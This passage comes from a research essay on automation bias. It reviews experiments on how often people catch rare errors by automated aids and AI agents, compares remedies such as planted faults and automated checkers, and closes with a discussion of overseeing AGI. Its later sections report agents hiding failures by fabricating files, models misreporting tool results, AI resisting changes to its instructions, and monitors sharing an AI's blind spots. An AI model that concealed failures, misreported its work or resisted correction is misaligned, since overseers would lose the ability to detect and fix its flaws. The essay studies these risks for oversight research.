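A second comparison in the same study suggests a longer-lasting effect. After the first three tasks, halfway through the session, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. Their confidence hardly changed and they did not check more often, but more of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the results better. This fits the idea that people become more careful only after failures they know about. Practice could also explain the improvement, since all the participants saw their results at the same point.

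### Clinicians and other experts

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial of doctors, who have more at stake than testers in an artificial workspace and may also have been trained to distrust the AI.

In that trial, in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

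Physicians given error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose recommendations were flawed in three of the six cases. This difference understates the effect of the errors because it includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician, summarizing what appears to be the same trial, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

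Radiologists have shown larger losses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

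In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to protect readers completely from an AI's false alarms. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without the AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating for suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times. But if the nine readers were evenly divided by experience, each group had only three, so the result may reflect those particular readers more than their experience.

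Failing to overrule an AI is sometimes reasonable. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Some benign masses look like cancer, and a reader who considers a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary follow-up has good reason to leave them flagged.

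Experts outside medicine also missed many planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings contained an error. They caught 44% of the errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

A person can also reject an error without knowing the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system passed to people because the AI was unsure. People shown the AI's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 29% of the time. The AI was wrong on 76 of the questions, so even frequent errors did not make people much better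 at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

### Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of the older finding about reliability. Online participants searched 120 cloudy images for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around any T it supposedly detected, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% depending on the group. The researchers simulated the AI because a real one might make mistakes on the same images that people find hard.

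Overall performance improved as the AI became more accurate, but participants became less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high. Researchers had expected this pattern from the gauge experiments. Participants also did much worse when the AI missed a T than when it boxed the wrong shape. A box shows people which shape to check, whereas an unmarked T could be anywhere in the image. Foroughi and colleagues had found the same difference between misses and false alarms with older kinds of automation.

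The researchers excluded anyone who classified fewer than 60% of the images correctly, which may explain part of the effect of accuracy. This rule would keep people who blindly followed the 95% accurate AI but might exclude those who blindly followed the 50% accurate one, so the groups with less accurate AIs may have lost some of their least watchful members. The errors were also far from rare, since even the most accurate AI made six in 120 images.

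Other experiments vary something related to accuracy, such as how accurate people are told the AI is. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 94 people judge whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a real AI that was right about 93% of the time. They told participants that the AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, although it was always the same AI. Their statistical estimates imply the following rates for a typical person and pair of faces.

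| | Told the AI is 95% accurate | Told the AI is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 95% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 73% | 79% |

People who expected more errors caught more of them, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. Because the AI was usually right, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall performance did not differ significantly. Some of the drop when the AI was wrong may also have occurred because those faces were harder, the problem that Matzen and colleagues avoided.

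Kokje and colleagues also review an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first saw only correct predictions from the AI and received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. This supports the idea that people check automation less because it has succeeded before, which the life-support experiments had not confirmed.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues studied 577 participants and varied the error rate of a diagram-drawing AI between 10%, 30% and 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but choosing whether to use a tool is different from noticing when it fails. Recruiters remain one of the few professional groups studied working with AIs of different accuracy.

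### What happens in real work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that missed AI errors were harming a software company whose management had asked for twice as much output. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the changes, but the share of changes that undid an earlier one declined slightly.

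Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, but the total number of changes roughly tripled.

A revert shows that somebody noticed a problem and thought it serious enough to undo the change. If AI had suddenly begun to break the company's software, reverts would probably have risen. He and his colleagues also found that developers did not make an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

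The share of reverts leaves out defects that nobody has found. If people examined less code and so noticed fewer faults, the share could stay level or fall while more faults got through. Developers may also repair a faulty change without undoing it, and some defects take longer than two weeks to cause trouble. But the share could also stay flat because the automated reviewers caught the faults that people no longer looked for.

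He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level while all changes grew to 1.8 times. More changes therefore went wrong in ways that people noticed, even though they made up a smaller share of the total. When a company makes three times as many changes, the number of faults that people overlook can also rise even if their share falls.

Thinner review also occurs outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public records of code changes at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers.

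By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no trace of AI, so either people were using AI without leaving a trace or reviewers were commenting less for other reasons too. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers read less carefully or that the code had fewer problems.

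A person who finds few of the errors can still be useful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments that AI agents ran with a human on the team. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' known errors. The agents often caught an error before the human had a chance to, and the total leaves out errors that everyone missed, so these percentages are not detection rates in the usual sense. The agents tended to find problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

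### What the AI studies have yet to test

The best-supported parallel with older automation is that people overseeing AI accept wrong output even when evidence against it is available. Programmers, physicians, radiologists and people matching faces have all done this. There is also some evidence that people notice an AI's misses less often than its false alarms, and that they can have the evidence of an error in front of them without recognising it.

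The evidence linking reliability to detection is weaker. Matzen and colleagues found the link using a simulated AI and a simple visual task, and no study described here tested it with professionals whose AI fails less than once in a hundred cases. Anthropic's testers came closest to facing a rare error, but they all used equally reliable agents, so their results can't show whether detection varies with reliability.

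None of these studies repeated the 1993 comparison between constant and changing reliability. That comparison matters for AI because developers update their systems often, and a system may be excellent at one kind of task and poor at another. The studies also did not compare agents that only propose changes with agents that also carry them out, a comparison that would test the lumberjack effect.

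Anthropic's method could provide some of the missing evidence. Half of the testers could work with an agent that makes an obvious mistake every few minutes, and the other half with one that makes no obvious mistakes. Both agents would then propose the same dangerous command. With 1,053 testers, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 13.6% and 20%. The testers would need to work on code they cared about, so that they, as well as the experimenters, would consider approving the command a mistake.

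## What helps people catch rare failures?

Telling Skitka's students to verify each directive made little difference, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency either. People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure, but good automation rarely fails. A presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes an automation failure that occurs 0.1% of the time as a "black swan" that the typical user never encounters. How often a user encounters one depends heavily on workload, and a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would face such a failure about every two weeks. But a reviewer who overlooks the failure learns nothing from it, so some remedies introduce artificial failures.

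### Failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students and the simulated life-support system from Manzey's experiments. The experimenters warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed during an hour of training, when it did not report two of ten faults. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenters then told them how well they had done, so anyone who overlooked a failure found out.

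In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only been given the warning, 8 of 10 (80%) did not respond in time, compared with 2 of 11 (18%) of those who had experienced failures in training. The students trained with failures had also watched more closely while the aid was silent, opening 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

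The difference between the groups had disappeared by the aid's next silent failure, three faults later, which only two students in each group missed. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. People in the gauge experiments kept missing failures, but there a missed fault cleared itself after ten seconds. In the life-support simulation, the cabin's readings keep drifting until someone orders a repair, so even a student who reacted too late probably found out what had happened.

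The training did not help students catch wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of them accepted it, about the same number in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the readings any more often when the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include every way the automation can fail, which is difficult if the designers don't know them all.

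It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) gives more detail on the life-support experiment in which 11 of 88 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. The aid had already given half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end, and the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference overall.

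| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Had already seen a failure | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 accepted | 6 of 22 accepted |
| 20 | 2 of 22 accepted | 3 of 22 accepted |

Seeing the aid fail early clearly helped students catch a wrong diagnosis that came after five correct ones. After 20 correct ones, it made a difference of one student, but there were so few errors that chance could explain the smaller benefit. The benefit did not fade on another measure, how thoroughly students checked the aid. Over four half-hour blocks, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. They also trusted the aid less for the whole session, although their trust gradually recovered.

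Even if the benefit does last for 20 cases, an overseer whose automation fails once in 1,000 cases would need refresher training long before the next real failure. If refreshers were frequent enough, they would amount to putting failures into the work itself.

### Planting faults in real work

While an airport security officer screens baggage, the X-ray system sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer finds it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that these images make threats seem more common, give officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and let airports measure how well officers do. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain officers who find too few of the images and let them resume work only after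 they pass a test.

When real faults are very rare, it takes many planted ones to raise the fault rate that the overseer encounters. With one real fault in 1,000 cases, adding nine planted faults raises that rate to about 1%, and adding 110 raises it to 10%.

A higher apparent rate can make people search more thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A higher apparent rate can also make people more willing to report something doubtful. If one scan in 1,000 has a tumour, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and d′ is 2, the formula for the best threshold implies that the ideal doctor reports almost nothing and catches fewer than 1% of tumours. If planted tumours lead the doctor to act as though one scan in ten had a tumour, the doctor catches 46%, but also raises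 about 180 false alarms per 10,000 scans, or roughly 40 for each extra tumour found. That may be acceptable at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a bag, but less so in a clinic, where it means a biopsy.

Laboratory tests confirm the change in readiness. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The experimenters interrupted the search with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so they had not become better at telling targets from harmless objects. Two later studies, one of working baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer,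 found that bursts improved that ability as well. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe asked whether planted targets are a better use of people's time than a second reader. Volunteers searched cloudy images for a faint letter or a fuzzy disc, present in 4% of the images. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled their disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images with planted targets, so that 44% of the images they saw contained a target. These volunteers knew that targets had been planted and why.

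In the letter search, people with planted targets took 23 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 14 seconds in the two-reader arrangement. In both searches, planting led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because they compared planting with a second reader, not with doing nothing. An organisation that already pays for two readers has little reason to switch, and switching would not save it much work, since a rate of 44% requires about seven planted images for every ten real ones.

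Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. In another experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searching for any kind of tool missed fewer rare tools if a different tool appeared often. But when people had to look for both a water bottle and a gun, a bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 planted images from the airport where they worked. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. When the system had added a threat to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked wrong, compared with only 8% of those with a bag.

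If officers learn to spot these flaws, they will find planted guns more easily than real ones. The officers' 88% detection rate for planted images at this airport would then overstate how well they detect real threats. The ratings don't prove this, because the officers were looking for flaws after an hour's instruction on what to look for. When simply asked whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14% of the images. Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that the system still serves its purpose.

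*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a large amount of data and using a large, representative library of threats when scoring individual officers. If an officer finds 88% of 50 planted images, the score's margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so two officers with quite different scores may be equally good. With 500 images, the margin is about three points.

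In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. Reviewers who miss them would get a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results for other purposes. They haven't tested the idea. Anthropic's dangerous command and the silent defects in Dissanayake's study were also planted, but to measure how many errors people catch. Neither study tested whether planting errors regularly helps people catch more.

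Planting errors is riskier in software review than in baggage screening, where a planted gun is only an image on the screen. If a reviewer approves a planted bug, it may reach customers unless another system reliably removes it. People can also plant only errors they know about, and the errors that most need catching may be ones nobody has noticed yet.

### Varying reliability and handing the task back

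Deliberately making nearly perfect automation worse from time to time would not be worthwhile, even though people in the 1993 gauge experiment caught far more failures when reliability kept changing. Suppose a routine fails once in 1,000 cases and the overseer has stopped watching, so that failure gets through. If varying the routine's reliability led the overseer to catch 82% of failures, as in that experiment, more failures would still get through than before if the average failure rate rose above about 5.6 per 1,000. Alternating between 99.9% reliability and the 56.25% used in 1993 would produce about 219 failures per 1,000 cases, of which 39 would get through.

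Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, suggest a gentler version for submarine crews who oversee an AI that sorts warnings of cyberattacks. The system would sometimes force a person to review cases it could have handled alone, partly so that its reliability did not seem constant. Forced reviews alone probably would not have this effect. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a person must review one case in 20, chosen at random, the reviews will turn up one failure in every 20,000 cases. The AI will seem as reliable as before unless some of the reviewed cases contain planted errors.

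Conklin and colleagues propose a form of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Other designs have used brain activity, heart rate or mistakes on the task to decide when to shift work. Conklin and colleagues would instead estimate how busy the crew is from what the submarine is doing, such as its depth and the number of vessels it is tracking. The crew would review only the most important cases when busy and more when they have time. They acknowledge that letting the AI handle more when crews are busy may teach crews to approve whatever it does, and they have not yet tested whether their estimate predicts how well crews review.

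A simpler approach is to hand the whole task back to people for a while. This maintains their skills and makes them look at the gauges again, but it doesn't show them the automation failing, because the automation is off. In Johnson's meta-analysis, adaptive automation reduced workload and moderately improved performance, but neither result shows that it helps people catch rare failures.

Handing back live work also has a drawback that grows as automation improves. In the warning-light experiment, students corrected 95.8% of faults with the best light and 73.2% without one. If they had to work without the light for ten minutes in every hour, they would leave about 4.5% of the hour's faults uncorrected in those ten minutes alone. That is more than the 4.2% they left with the light on all the time, so no improvement in the other 50 minutes could make up for it. Manual practice is better suited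 to a simulator, or to real cases that the automation checks afterwards.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People can do a task themselves and still use an automated system's advice if they record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, and look again if the two differ. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it stops people from being drawn towards the machine's answer and leaves a record that others can examine later.

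People might catch many more of an aid's errors if they had to commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's. In the first life-support experiment, nearly all the students without an aid correctly diagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong, so most of the aided students could presumably have done the same. Some might still have given up the right answer when they saw that the aid's diagnosis was different.

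Committing to an independent judgement on every case means the person does all the work. If the automation is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each case takes a minute, an overseer will spend nearly 17 hours judging cases for each failure that comes up. Mitchell and colleagues also point to early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Committing to a judgement on a random sample of cases would take less time and keep people in practice, but it would catch only the failures in the sample.

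In some jobs, people might need to work out only part of the answer beforehand. A programmer can't write a whole program just to check an agent's, but can decide what the program should do in a few tricky cases. In Dissanayake's study, writing down the correct balance after a refund would have given programmers a test that exposed the missing refunds. This works only for requirements the programmer thinks of.

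Holding people accountable for their decisions could motivate them to make this effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers should not benefit when the AI's output is approved, and that employers should drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. It is harder to decide what to hold overseers accountable for, because real failures are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, a reviewer who handles 5,000 cases a year will see only about five. Even a good reviewer who catches 80% of failures will catch three or fewer of those five in about one year in four. The employer may not even learn about the missed failures. Planted faults are a fairer way to judge reviewers because there are more of them and the employer knows where they are.

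### Showing what the automation is doing

Overseers can check automation more quickly when the evidence is in front of them. Wickens argues that displays that show what the automation is doing and why, or clearly show the raw data it uses, can soften the effect of a failure without losing any of automation's benefit. He calls this a possible "free lunch", in contrast to automating less, which reduces both the harm and the benefit.

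Trapsilawati's experiments involved 48 people with experience of air traffic control. An automated aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, such as having one of them climb. After several blocks of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to a third. Such a conflict is hard to foresee on an ordinary radar screen, which shows traffic from above. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes and the recommended path.

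Performance fell at this first failure, but much less among people with the side view. They also did slightly better while the advice was correct, and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. The smaller drop is encouraging because it occurred at a first failure, among people who knew the work.

The side view gave people the information they needed to see that the advice was wrong, but it did not explain the aid's reasoning. An explanation may help less, because a system that has misread the evidence may repeat the mistake in its explanation. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations can also increase trust when they shouldn't. In the study of web agents by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an interface that laid out the agent's assumptions and evidence did not help people catch more wrong answers.

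Better displays are also less likely to help with silent failures. Trapsilawati's participants had just received advice about a specific pair of aircraft, so they knew where to look. Someone who received no advice might never look at the side view.

### Asking for fewer decisions

Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often after dozens of permission prompts, which suggests that people might decide better if they had fewer decisions to make. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent act freely within set limits, finish a logical unit of work, and then present all of it for review. The agent would still need explicit approval before a step with serious consequences.

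Grouping steps also makes errors less rare for the reviewer. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a person who approves steps one at a time sees an error in 0.1% of reviews. With batches of 50, nearly 5% of reviews include an error. Reviewers may take each batch more seriously as a result, but they have to find the one bad step among 50, and they find it only after the agent has carried it out. Batching therefore suits changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to a draft. Mitchell and colleagues offer no experiment that compares batches with single steps.

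Leaving people to choose or carry out the actions themselves also keeps them involved, but there is more evidence that this helps them take over after a failure than that it helps them notice one. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis about equally often whether or not it did the repairs for them.

### Adding an automated checker

A second machine can do the routine checking instead of a person. It doesn't get bored, and its detection rate need not fall when failures are rare. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. A person who catches half of them misses five, while a machine that catches 90% misses one.

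That advantage disappears if the two machines share weaknesses. If the checker can never detect half of the AI's mistakes and catches 90% of the rest, an average of 5.5 of every 10 mistakes get through. Even people often share weaknesses. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one person misses a rare target, a second person tends to miss it too.

The checker can also make the human reviewer's job more manageable. Suppose it catches nine of the ten mistakes but wrongly flags 1% of the correct cases. A person who reviews everything it flags will see about 109 cases, nine of which are real mistakes. That person has 99% less to read, and the failure rate among the cases they see is about 8% instead of 0.1%. But if the checker is less accurate or the volume is larger, there could be too many false alarms to handle. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey of security teams that received an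 average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false.

The remaining mistake is somewhere among nearly 9,900 cases that both machines have passed. Searching those by hand would cost too much, so the overseer's main task becomes making sure that the checker still works. This brings back the original monitoring problem, because a checker that has stopped detecting anything looks just like one with nothing to report, as the silent take-off warning did at Detroit. Engineers can use known faults here too, feeding thousands of them to the checker every night without the fatigue a person would suffer or any false alarms involving passengers. But if the checker does fail, people may have lost the skill to take over, as in Gan and Gan's model.

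### Which remedy has the best evidence?

None of these experiments tested whether people catch failures rarer than one in 1,000. Even cancers in North American breast screening are more common than that, at three or four per 1,000 women according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A ranking therefore has to be based on how rare the failures were in the tests, and on whether there is good reason to expect the same result when they are rarer.

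| Remedy, strongest evidence first | Rarest failures tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 2% of images | People found more targets but raised more false alarms |
| Failures during training | One wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | Clear benefit soon afterwards, uncertain later |
| Showing the raw data | First failure after several blocks of good advice | Smaller loss when the advice was wrong |
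| Handing the task back | No test of catching rare failures | Lower workload and moderately better performance overall |
| Committing first, accountability, fewer decisions | No test with rare failures | Unknown |
| Varying reliability on purpose | 28% of faults on average | People caught far more, but more failures would get through if the automation were nearly perfect |

Planted faults come first mainly because they raise the rate of faults that people see. If the planted faults look real, an overseer who sees one in every 50 cases is in much the same position whether real faults occur once in 1,000 cases or once in a million. Training, by contrast, helps only if its effect lasts until the next real failure, however many correct cases come before it.

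An automated checker is hard to rank against the other measures because its value depends on the particular machine. In a given workplace, it could have stronger evidence behind it than any of the others, since engineers can run it on 10,000 known faults and count how many it catches. They would still need people to look for faults that nobody had thought to include in the test.

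## What do the findings predict for oversight of highly reliable AI?

If people and automated checkers can't find every fault before an AI goes into use, its makers may still be able to fix it afterwards. Some plans for making advanced AI safe depend on this. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd expects the makers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as people can, to make its main goal following the instructions of the people in charge. If it turned out to be flawed, they could tell it to stop and then retrain it. Makers could instead try to give it human values, but they don't know how to specify those values precisely, and an AI that acted on the wrong ones might not let anyone change them.

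In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd writes that this would ease the need to get alignment right on the first real attempt. Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Herd doesn't claim it would remove the need, and thinks pausing development would probably be wiser than building AGI this way.

Researchers call an AI that accepts correction "corrigible". Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps people find out whether they built the right system and keeps them informed about what it is doing. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* quotes Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms writes that safety comes from wise oversight, and that the person in charge should be able to notice a dangerous misconception and correct it.

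The research on automation suggests an objection with three premises:

1. People can correct an AI's mistake only if someone notices it.
2. Mistakes become rarer as AI improves.
3. People catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare.

If all three are true, people will correct a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as it improves. More mistakes will get through only if the share people miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. But if fewer get through only because the AI makes fewer, its makers got it nearly right to begin with, and people's ability to correct it contributed little.

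### Who has to notice a mistake?

The AI might report its own mistakes, or someone other than the overseer might notice them. Herd wants people to tell the AI to be truthful, ask it how it would interpret various commands, have it predict the consequences of its plans, and study its internal workings, repeating all this as the AI becomes more capable. An overseer with an honest AI would depend much less on spotting errors unaided.

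However, an AI can report only the mistakes it recognises, and only if it is honest. Herd acknowledges that questioning won't work on an AI that is deceptive at its core, and that an AI might follow instructions in some areas but not in others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. They suggest giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a file that a tester has deleted, to see whether they admit they can't do them. This is an easy way to test honesty about obvious failures, but a flawed plan is much harder to recognise than a missing file.

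Noticing a mistake is also not enough if the AI resists correction. Herd points out in a later post that an AI trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. Herd suggests giving the AI standing orders to put shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third, but says this feels like a clumsy hack.

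A developer who learns of a flaw in an AI may be able to fix every copy. The overseer therefore doesn't have to catch every failure, as long as someone catches an example of each flaw soon enough. The laboratory experiments lack this advantage, just as a pilot who catches an engine fault saves only that engine.

### Will mistakes become rarer?

A better AI will usually make fewer mistakes on a fixed set of tasks. Herd says that current models rarely fail to follow instructions, though even one failure in 1,000 would intuitively be "far too many" for safety. But people give better AI more and harder work, so the total number of mistakes can rise while the rate on the old tasks falls.

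Some kinds of mistake may also become more common. Mitchell and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues, who found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made them more likely to make up tools or misreport what real tools did. Herd also expects AGI to remember its conclusions about how to interpret its goals, which could change its behavior after testing. A low failure rate in earlier tests would then be weak evidence about later failures.

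When mistakes become rarer, the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones in a year, and the overseer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or half of the total. If each caught mistake leads to a fix that prevents one like it the next year, 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones remain. An equally careful overseer will then catch only 18% of the total. The number of undetected mistakes falls, but only from 100 to 82.

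### What carries over from the laboratory?

In the experiments, people missed failures under conditions that are common in work with AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that the user of an agent is often also its overseer, and has to get a job done while approving actions, checking results and anticipating side effects. The agent usually succeeds, so skipping a check usually does no visible harm. Its errors may also come with no warning, like the faults that a gauge routine missed, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

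Some other differences could make oversight easier. People often review an AI's work after it has finished, so they don't have to catch a fault within ten seconds. They can run tests, ask a colleague or come back the next day. But extra time helps only if people use it well. Dissanayake's programmers could test the code however they liked and still missed most of the silent defects.

Overseers may also be unable to understand the AI's work, whereas anyone can learn to read a gauge. Harms compares overseeing a superintelligence to a preschooler vetting an adult's plans. Harms estimated that there is perhaps a 25% chance that people will need an AGI that works too fast, or in ways too complex, for a team of wise operators to verify.

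*Corrigibility scales to value alignment* answers that people can rely on an honest expert without following the expert's reasoning, as when a mechanic says that aligning a car's wheels will save fuel. That is reasonable for a car, because the owner can measure the fuel and ask another mechanic, but less reassuring for a plan whose results take years to appear and which no independent expert understands. The post acknowledges that people might get into the habit of endorsing whatever the AI proposes. Its author considers this risk easier to avoid than the biggest ones but is unsure how to analyse it. Experiments on automation suggest that the habit forms easily when the automation is usually right.

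Automated monitors can take over much of the checking, though they may share the AI's blind spots.

The largest difference is the failure rate. The premise that people catch a smaller share of failures when the rate falls below one in 1,000 is an extrapolation, and the Berlin warning-light results are consistent with detection rates from about 45% to almost zero.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 of an AI's actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 29 seconds for each. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that the overseer catches 10% of the harmful ones. The 10% is an assumption, slightly below the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command.

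A harmful action comes up once every ten days on average, and the first one the overseer catches is, on average, the tenth. The average wait for a first catch is therefore 100 days, and an average of nine harmful actions get through before it. There is an even chance that the first catch comes within about 70 days, and about a one-in-20 chance that it takes more than 300.

If the overseer also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real catch. Someone has to sort through the flags before the developers know what to correct.

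The results depend heavily on the detection rate, so the table also includes an overseer who catches 45% of harmful actions and one who catches 1%.

| | 45% caught | 10% caught | 1% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions up to and including the first catch, on average | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Average wait if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | 22 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| Average wait if 1 action in 1,000,000 is harmful | 6 years | 27 years | 274 years |

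Overseers take longer to catch a first harmful action when an AI is more reliable, but the average number of harmful actions up to and including that catch doesn't change. If they detect 10% of harmful actions, the average is ten, whether those ten occur over three months or 27 years. If the AI has several unrelated flaws, overseers find each one after it has caused an average of ten harmful actions.

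The wait is much shorter if many people oversee copies of the same AI and report what they find. With 1,000 overseers like this one, the first catch would probably come on the first day, but the action caught would still, on average, be the tenth harmful one. Pooling reports helps less with an AI that does unique work, such as running one company's research.

Herd's argument assumes that AI will take months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability, which leaves time to question it, shut it down and re-engineer it. If the transition took six months, a single overseer who caught 10% of harmful actions would have about a one-in-six chance of catching none. An overseer who caught none might reasonably conclude that the AI had no serious flaws.

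Showing that an overseer is good at the job takes longer still. If an organisation wants to be 95% confident that an overseer catches at least 90% of harmful actions, 29 catches in a row would be enough, because someone who catches exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of doing that (0.9²⁹). At one harmful action every ten days, that takes 290 days. If the overseer misses one, the organisation needs 46 harmful actions in total, which takes 460 days. Even an overseer who catches 95% has only about a 23% chance of catching all of the first 29.

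This calculation also assumes that the organisation eventually learns of every harmful action, including those the overseer missed. Otherwise, the overseer might have caught only 29 of 290 harmful actions. Planted tests avoid both problems, because the organisation knows how many there are and can run 29 in ten days by planting three a day. But the overseer would then encounter harmful actions about 30 times as often, so the result might not hold after the tests stopped.

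### Which missed failures matter?

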